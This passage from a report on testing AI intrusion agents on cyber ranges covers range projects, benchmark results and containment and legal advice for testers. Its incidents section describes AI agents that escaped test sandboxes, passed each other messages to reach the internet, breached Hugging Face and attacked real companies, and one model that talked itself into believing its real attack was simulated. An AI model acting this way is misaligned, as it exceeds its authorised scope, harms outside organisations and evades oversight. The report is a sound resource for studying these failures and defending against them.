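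Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the network and Lore aren't public. They can download the records described in *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, but developers could also train future models on them.

### Belgium's two projects

Belgium is trying to build something similar. Cylab, the Royal Military Academy's cyber defence laboratory, has two projects funded by the defence ministry, both running from August 2024 to August 2028.

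Cylab is developing a scenario language and software that carries out the scenarios. Its paper *Automated red teaming for cyber range-based training* gives two reasons for the work. Belgium has too few experts to play the attackers in every training session, and an automated attacker performs the same way each time, which matters when an exercise decides who gets a certificate.

Cylab's *Automated Red Teaming Cyber Range Trainings* describes a more ambitious project, an attacker that would start without any knowledge of the network, explore it, and use existing hacking tools to break in. Its developers also want it to learn by itself and behave like a person. They hope to use it to test detection systems as well as to train people.

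These goals partly conflict. An attacker that learns and improvises won't behave the same way each time, so two trainees could face attacks of different difficulty. Cylab could freeze the attacker's software for an exam, or record one of its attacks and replay it, but a recorded attack can't react to what the trainee does. Lore's developers face the same choice when they add a language model.

Cylab's project page has no results from the self-directed attacker and still lists the status as "scheduled", although the start date has passed.

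### AI defenders at Locked Shields

CCDCOE's best-documented AI work is on defence. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI blue team might work at Locked Shields. The researchers come from the Netherlands Defence Academy, CCDCOE, TalTech and the Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss agency armasuisse.

In their 2021 design, sensors collect network traffic, event logs and messages from users. A database combines this information, and AI models search it for signs of an attack. Control software then selects a response, such as blocking an address, changing a setting or restarting a machine.

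Language models could add to this design by turning users' complaints into technical tasks, finding insecure settings and writing the reports that earn points at Locked Shields. The researchers recommend starting with these tasks because they expect language models to improve most on older methods there. They warn that a model may invent facts and that a fully automated team would have nobody to notice. They also worry that an attacker could trick the model into issuing harmful commands.

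Detection also remains difficult. In the LSPR24 data from the 2024 rehearsal, the widely used detection program Suricata raised many alarms when there was no malicious traffic. An AI blue team that acted on every alarm might do as badly as the simplest program on CRATE.

Dijk and colleagues present a plan and a dataset but report no score for an AI team. They point out that Locked Shields takes place only once a year, which is too seldom to develop a system, so they propose a range where automated attackers and defenders could fight year-round without human help. FOI has already built a modest version on CRATE.

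In 2025, Ungureanu told SecurityWeek that CCDCOE's internal AI research would bring it closer to "a fully automated Blue Team". Swiss Cyber Storm's *Automation of Cyber Defense* announces a cyber range demonstration of early prototypes that could support human defenders or work independently. CCDCOE's Joint AI Research Team defended a network in the March 2026 rehearsal. Comparing its score with those of the 15 other teams would be the most useful result, since all 16 defended equal copies of the network.

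Humans with automated tools play the attackers at Locked Shields, so even a good result there would measure only AI defence. It would still be useful for testing AI intruders, because those tests need capable defenders that start every run in the same state.

### Claude as five hacking groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model attacker against AI defenders on a range from CYBER RANGES, a company in Cyprus that provides exercises for governments and armed forces. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's name for skilled hacking groups, many of them state-backed.

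Claude Opus 4.6 was told to imitate five real attack groups, using descriptions of their methods. Each imitation attacked two networks, and on each network it faced two defenders in separate runs. One defender ran on Opus 4.6 and the other on alias2-mini, a much smaller model from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. There were 20 runs.

The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. One network copied a technology company and had about 20 machines, some of which still had preset passwords. The other was part of a military scenario and had about 15 machines at a healthcare provider and a government agency, with stricter barriers between its parts.

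The attackers got into several machines in every run on the company network. The table shows how many they controlled completely.

| Group that Claude imitated | Country | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | Russia | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | China | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | Russia | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 8 | 10 |
| **Average** | | **4.6** | **9.8** |

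On the military network, the attackers compromised no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the other run, the attacker imitating APT44 compromised two, but only after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout determined the outcome, regardless of the group or the defending model. They may be right, but the experiment can't show this, because the two networks differed in more than layout and the researchers found that changing preset passwords before the attack was the most effective defence.

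The attackers probably also had too little time to take over the military network, even if there had been no defenders. They had five and a half hours. In the same team's earlier tests, an AI attacker without any opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take over the military one. The researchers argue that more time would not have helped because the attackers had run out of new things to try and were repeating scans, but the attacker in the earlier tests did eventually take over the network.

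The count of ten wins out of ten on the company network is also generous. The researchers define a win as control of the whole Windows domain, or of at least three machines after moving through the network. When Opus 4.6 was defending, the APT44 imitation took only the two firewalls. The researchers count that run as a win, but it doesn't seem to meet either condition.

The defenders often performed poorly. In three of the ten company runs, they never noticed the attacker. In another, the defender noticed after about eight minutes but still lost 12 machines, including its own. One defender left a readable password while trying to secure the network, and another locked itself out. In eight runs, the attackers took over a management tool that the defenders used to control the company's computers.

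A person might have made fewer of these mistakes, so we can't infer from the results how the same agent would fare against a human blue team. The results do show that adding an AI defender doesn't necessarily make a passive range hard. In the team's earlier tests, AI defenders lowered attackers' success by 0 to 55%.

Some events also raise doubts about containment. In one run on the military network, an attack crashed the range's console. In another, the attacker mapped about 40 machines, though the scenario has only about 15, so it may have seen parts of the platform that weren't supposed to be targets. The researchers say the range had no connection to the public internet, but Opus 4.6 normally runs on remote servers, so something must have carried text between the model and the range.

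### Could the agent pass for a Russian or Chinese group?

Balassone and colleagues mainly argue that anyone with a good model can now copy the habits investigators often use to identify the hacking group behind an attack. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques each imitation used appeared in the real group's public profile.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many groups use the same common techniques and an agent can match a profile without resembling one group in particular. All five imitations started the same way, and none disguised its communications or removed its traces as skilled groups do. They used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in the profiles. The researchers write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance" to the groups they imitated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that investigators could confuse the two.

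The similarity between the five imitations is more useful for a tester to know about. If instructions to act like a different group hardly change the first steps, the five imitations may be closer to five attempts by one attacker than to five kinds of attacker.

The authors also had a commercial interest in the results, though they declare no competing interests. Several work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software and alias2-mini, and another works for CYBER RANGES. They conclude that alias2-mini did as well strategically as Opus 4.6, although it lost twice as many machines on the company network. The European Innovation Council, an EU body that supports new technology, funded the work. Someone without a product in the test should repeat it, though these interests don't make the figures false.

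### An AI attacker from Switzerland and Estonia

CR14 is part of a smaller project with a similar aim. In May 2025 the Estonian range company CybExer and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus began joint research on AI for both sides of an exercise. By October this research had led to a development project that includes CR14, according to CybExer's *Advancing AI-Driven Cyber Defence with armasuisse's Cyber-Defence Campus*. The project's budget is more than €700,000, of which Enterprise Estonia, a state agency that supports business, is paying €494,200.

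The planned product would combine AI, offensive tools and range technology. Its AI attacker is meant to change tactics when defenders respond, so that exercises no longer need a large human red team. Automatic scoring already works on CybExer's platform, but the AI attacker and the defensive tools are still in development.

CybExer admits that it is hard to make an attacker adapt and to judge whether it has. An attacker with many prepared responses could look adaptive for an hour or two. One way to check would be to change the defence halfway through an attack, in a way the developers hadn't anticipated, and compare the result with a run in which the defence stays the same.

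The partners have agreed to publish their results as far as security, classification and intellectual property allow. The development work takes place on CybExer's range, so CR14's participation doesn't mean that an AI attacker has run on any of the foundation's four ranges.

### CITADEL Range

CR14 also leads CITADEL Range, a project to develop tools for the EU's armed forces. It runs from November 2025 to May 2029 and has a budget of €60.4 million, including €48 million from the European Defence Fund. That is more than 80 times the Swiss-Estonian development budget, though AI is only one part of CITADEL Range.

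Sources disagree on how many organisations are taking part in the project. CybExer (2026) lists 39 from 18 EU countries, while *CITADEL Range*, from the KIOS research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists 36 partners from 19 countries. The lists may date from different stages of the project or count associated organisations differently. KIOS also says that more than 19 defence ministries are helping to fund the project.

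CybExer leads the AI work and coordinates the other partners' teams. They are to develop six things:

- a common AI framework for exercises
- software that creates exercise content
- an AI red team
- an AI blue team
- an AI moderator
- tools for analysis and reports

A moderator normally keeps an exercise on track, as the white team does. If the AI moderator makes an attack easier when the trainees struggle, that would help them learn but make a comparison between two attackers unreliable. A tester would need to turn that function off, or at least record every change it made.

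Training also calls for an AI red team that students can learn from, whereas testers want to find out the most an AI intruder can do. CITADEL's red team could still be a useful reference attacker, as Lore is on CRATE, if its developers keep a fixed version.

KIOS says the project will produce seven tools that share a common protocol and work with existing ranges. This compatibility is probably the project's most important feature for testing AI intruders. If Estonia and another member state could connect the same attacker to their ranges, they could compare results without first building identical platforms. The project has more than two years left to run, and neither CybExer nor KIOS reports a test of the AI red team.

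### How much has anyone measured?

The table puts these attackers beside the ones from this year's exercises in Singapore and Tallinn.

| Attacker | Where it ran | Opponent | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | Sweden's state range | None, software or people | Hundreds of runs with detailed scores |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as five groups | Commercial range | AI defenders | 20 runs |
| AI agents at CIDeX 2026 | Singapore's national exercise | Human teams with AI tools | Could take over a network "within hours" |
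| AI agents at Crossed Swords 2026 | CCDCOE's exercise | Not clear | None on the agents' performance |
| Belgian and Swiss-Estonian attackers, CITADEL's red team | Still in development | Not applicable | None |

Only Lore has been both run on a state range and measured in detail, but it is not an AI intrusion agent in the sense of a language model with tools. The CIDeX agents appear to be the closest match for the question, but one statement about their speed isn't a measured test. AISI has carefully measured language models on its own ranges, though without human defenders.

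FOI would need to add the least to test a language model. It already has a network that resets cleanly, a record of how much damage Lore does there, and results from five human defenders. A language model could attack the same 37 machines under the same rules as Lore. FOI's researchers would probably need to lengthen the two-hour limit, which they set to suit Lore, and rerun Lore for the longer period.

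## What would an outside tester have to arrange?

A university laboratory that wants to know how far a new AI agent would get on a national range such as Sweden's CRATE would have to connect the model, run it enough times to trust the result, keep it inside the range, and agree terms with the range's operator and the model's developer. This would probably take months, so the laboratory should first check whether a range it can download or rent would answer its question.

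### Why not download or rent a range?

In June 2026 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released a free set of ranges for testing AI attackers. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight company-like networks with 156 machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Only 43 of the machines lie on a route through a network. The rest are decoys, which take up an agent's time. The software supplied with the ranges builds the targets, runs the agents, cleans up after each run and checks for evidence that an agent controlled a machine.

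Liu and colleagues tested six models three times each. An agent had up to two hours per task, and up to 150 steps on a web application or 500 on a network.

| Model | Web flaws exploited (average) | Network tasks solved (average) | Network tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
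| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

When the researchers told the agents where the weaknesses were and what kind to expect, GPT-5.5's averages rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Without these hints, agents wasted many steps on decoys and often failed to look for the passwords they needed next on machines they had taken over. They also set off alarms repeatedly. The two models that solved Zero Energy are newer than all six tested here and would probably score higher.

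AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and Windows domains (the central account systems that many companies use). Some of its networks have a simulated defender, but none has a human one. Anyone can download the set, so future models may have trained on it.

Commercial ranges are the other alternative. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, hosts them and runs several copies at once. Its scenarios have known routes to the goal, which makes partial progress easier to score. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) describes a rival product with thousands of targets, meant for companies and governments. In Hack The Box's April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy tasks but did far worse than people on tasks with several steps. That result is too old to be a guide to today's models, and both companies' descriptions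 of their products are sales material.

Borrowing a national range is worthwhile if the test needs human defenders, a working water plant, or a network that cannot have been in any model's training data. The laboratory should still try its agent on AgentCyberRange first, because faults in the agent's software are easier to find in its own facilities than during a two-month booking.

An outside tester also needs the developer's help, because models on general release have safeguards against hacking. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of Liu and colleagues' trials, which they left out of their figures for that model. Developers can switch off some safeguards for an outside test, as Anthropic does for its own.

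### Where should the model run?

An agent's model and the software that carries out its commands can run in different places.

| Arrangement | Who learns about the network | Opening in the barrier | Effect on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and model inside the range | Tester and range operator | None | The model is probably weaker |
| Software inside, model reached through a filtered gateway | The developer too | One outgoing connection | Defenders may notice the model's traffic |
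| Software and model outside, with a remote command line into the range | The developer too | One incoming connection | A short delay on each command |

**Everything inside.** Running the model inside the range is the natural choice for a classified network. It requires GPUs and a model whose weights the tester can obtain, which rules out most of the strongest models. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, whose developers generally publish the weights, solved 6–12% of the network tasks in AgentCyberRange, while GPT-5.5 solved 31.7%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried three models, including the small alias2-mini, and found that only Claude Opus 4.6 could keep up a long intrusion on all their ranges. A test with a weak model could therefore badly underestimate a well-equipped intruder. The computer that runs the model should also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that took it over could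 change its own records.

With a filtered gateway, the agent's software runs inside the range and can contact only the developer's servers. The developer receives everything the agent reads, including passwords and the layout of the network, so if the range copies a real power grid, the grid's owner may refuse to allow this. Some developers also offer web search on their own servers, and the tester has to switch that off, or the agent could reach the internet through the permitted connection. The model's traffic should travel over a separate management network, because the defenders could otherwise identify the intruder by its constant traffic to an AI company's servers.

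The tester could give the agent **a remote command line** on a machine inside the range. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a version of this on commercial ranges. Each agent started on its own machine, joined the range through a VPN and received login details for a machine inside. The researchers told the agents to do all their work from that machine, but the instruction alone would not stop an agent from working elsewhere. The link should carry only the command line, and the software outside should never run the model's commands on its own computer. With those precautions, this is probably the best arrangement for an unclassified range, because the sandbox needs no internet access and a real intruder's model would normally be outside the victim's network too.

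A model that runs on its developer's servers can also become unavailable during a trial. In June 2026 a US export-control directive made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension effectively shut the models off for all customers, according to *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) for the think tank Carnegie Europe. The laboratory should agree on a substitute model before it books the range.

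### How many runs are enough?

The figures in this part are illustrative. If the agent takes over the network in three of ten runs, the best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten runs are too few to make that estimate precise. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Successes | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
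|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 17% to 47% |

An agent that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of almost a third, which matters if a government wants to use the result as evidence that a model is safe.

Comparing two agents is harder still. If both have a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least 30 percentage points, such as three successes against six, will appear by luck in about a quarter of comparisons with ten runs each. With forty runs each, a gap that large will appear in only about one comparison in a hundred.

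The calculation assumes that runs are independent and happen under the same conditions. Leftover files from earlier runs, or defenders who improve during the week, would make the real uncertainty larger.

Suppose the scenario has 50 machines. Forty runs require 2,000 machine builds. If each run takes a day and the range can hold ten sandboxes at once, the trial takes four days and needs 500 machines at a time. With one sandbox, it would need only 50 machines but take forty days. At the average machine size in the KYPO example, 500 machines need about 1.4 TB of memory and 14 TB of disk.

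Four days is a minimum, because staff have to rebuild the sandboxes between rounds. Some runs will also fail for technical reasons, so the laboratory should book time for a fifth round. A day per run may also be too short. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and forty runs of that length would take about a week in ten sandboxes. At the median cost of $429 per run, the model alone would cost about $17,000.

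The laboratory should fix each run's computing budget in advance and publish it with the results, because a success rate is hard to interpret without it. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two ranges. According to its abstract, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly equal gain, and AISI saw no plateau.

### How agents under test reached real organisations

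In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents exploited flaws in this service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. A gateway to a model could fail in the same way, so it should store nothing that agents can write, and each sandbox should have its own gateway.

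An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some private data. The alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

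Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. A tester should therefore check that somebody can finish the scenario, and tell the agent that it may give up. The check is harder on a range like Zero Energy, where the designers plant no route to the goal.

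Anthropic's agents didn't have to break out of their test environments, because the machines had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied some of Anthropic's test environments. The prompts told Claude that the machines had no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look.

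In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular, the contractor, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had believed no real organisation used the name. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Operators should therefore check every fictional name in a scenario against the real internet.

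In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest case went undetected for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments behind a similar disclosure by Meta and a separate case involving OpenAI's models. One contractor's weaknesses can therefore affect several developers. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes these cases from AISI's, in which the agent went beyond its task but did not escape its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access. Withholding that access would have prevented AISI's incident, whereas at OpenAI the barrier itself failed.

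Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later also identified two problems with the models' behaviour, including "motivated reasoning", according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The model that published the package had worked out that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated can therefore backfire. Giving it a list of permitted targets is safer, because the list remains correct if the barrier fails.

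On a borrowed range, someone should test every path to the internet from inside the sandbox before the first run and after any change. Someone also has to watch the runs live. OpenAI has software that monitors a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running during the tests in which agents got into Hugging Face. The company says the current version would have raised an alert more than a day before they did. An outside tester may not receive a model's full reasoning, and should ask the developer to share or monitor it.

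OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is a long time if the agent can get out of its sandbox. A range operator could disconnect the sandbox immediately and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm would mean losing only one run.

OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. A tester could keep those in place for safety, but the results would then be less informative about an intruder who removes them.

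### What the agreement should cover

The laboratory needs an agreement with the range operator and another with the developer. The two must be compatible, or the developer might insist on keeping records that the operator wants destroyed.

An outside tester would need permission for the agent's attacks, because computer-misuse laws generally forbid entering a computer without it. A range operator can give permission for its own machines but not necessarily for a cloud provider's, and part of Locked Shields runs in a commercial cloud. The permission and the agent's prompt should contain the same list of addresses that the agent may attack. The list should exclude the management network, the scoring server and other users' sandboxes.

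The operator will have logs of the machines and network, the laboratory will have logs of the agent's commands, and the developer may have the model's side of the conversation. The agreement should say who checks these logs, how often, and what triggers an alarm. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both held the main evidence of their incidents but reviewed it only after something outside the tests prompted them. The agreement should also require the parties to warn any outside organisation that an agent reaches. They should keep the logs for much longer than the three months that Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed.

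The developer should promise not to train on the logs, or its next model will have seen the scenario. An independent reviewer may still need the logs after an incident. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, broad access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. A range operator could agree to similar access if the reviewer kept the network's layout secret.

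An operator can keep a network secret and still allow the laboratory to publish the number of runs and successes, the budget, and the time until detection. The laboratory should also insist on the right to publish failures and breaches of containment.

Agents may also find unknown flaws in real software. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The agreement should specify who tells the software's maker and how long to wait before publishing.

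On a classified range, the laboratory's staff would need security clearance, and the developer's staff might too if they could see the logs. Asking for an unclassified scenario would be simpler. Some countries also restrict exports of intrusion tools, which might cover attack programs that the agent writes during a run. A lawyer in each country should check whether these restrictions apply before any logs cross a border.

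**Liability.** The parties can divide the costs of an accident among themselves, but their contract doesn't bind a company that the agent attacks. NICT's terms for StarBED make the user liable, and a university laboratory could hardly pay for a breach as large as Hugging Face's. The laboratory should ask the developer to share the risk, and check whether its own insurance covers an agent that acts without instructions.

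### Gaps in the European rules

In Europe, the contract has to set many of the rules for a test because the law has few that cover AI agents while they are running. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a test for an army on CR14 might fall outside the act, while a similar test at a university might not.

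EU certification assesses a product before it goes on sale, on the assumption that its behaviour will stay the same, but an agent's behaviour changes with its tools and surroundings. The rules give little guidance on what a running agent may access, how to record its actions, or when someone must stop it.

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue for new rules, mainly for agents that companies and governments use in their daily work. Existing law might cover more of a range test than their paper suggests. But their proposals would work well as contract terms: live monitoring, limits on the agent's actions, incident reports, and the power to suspend a system whose behaviour changes.

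They also doubt that a single certificate can keep up with agents that need testing against active defenders. A single trial on a range has the same limitation, because its result applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools. The laboratory should ask the operator to save the scenario and agree in advance to a second trial when the next version appears.
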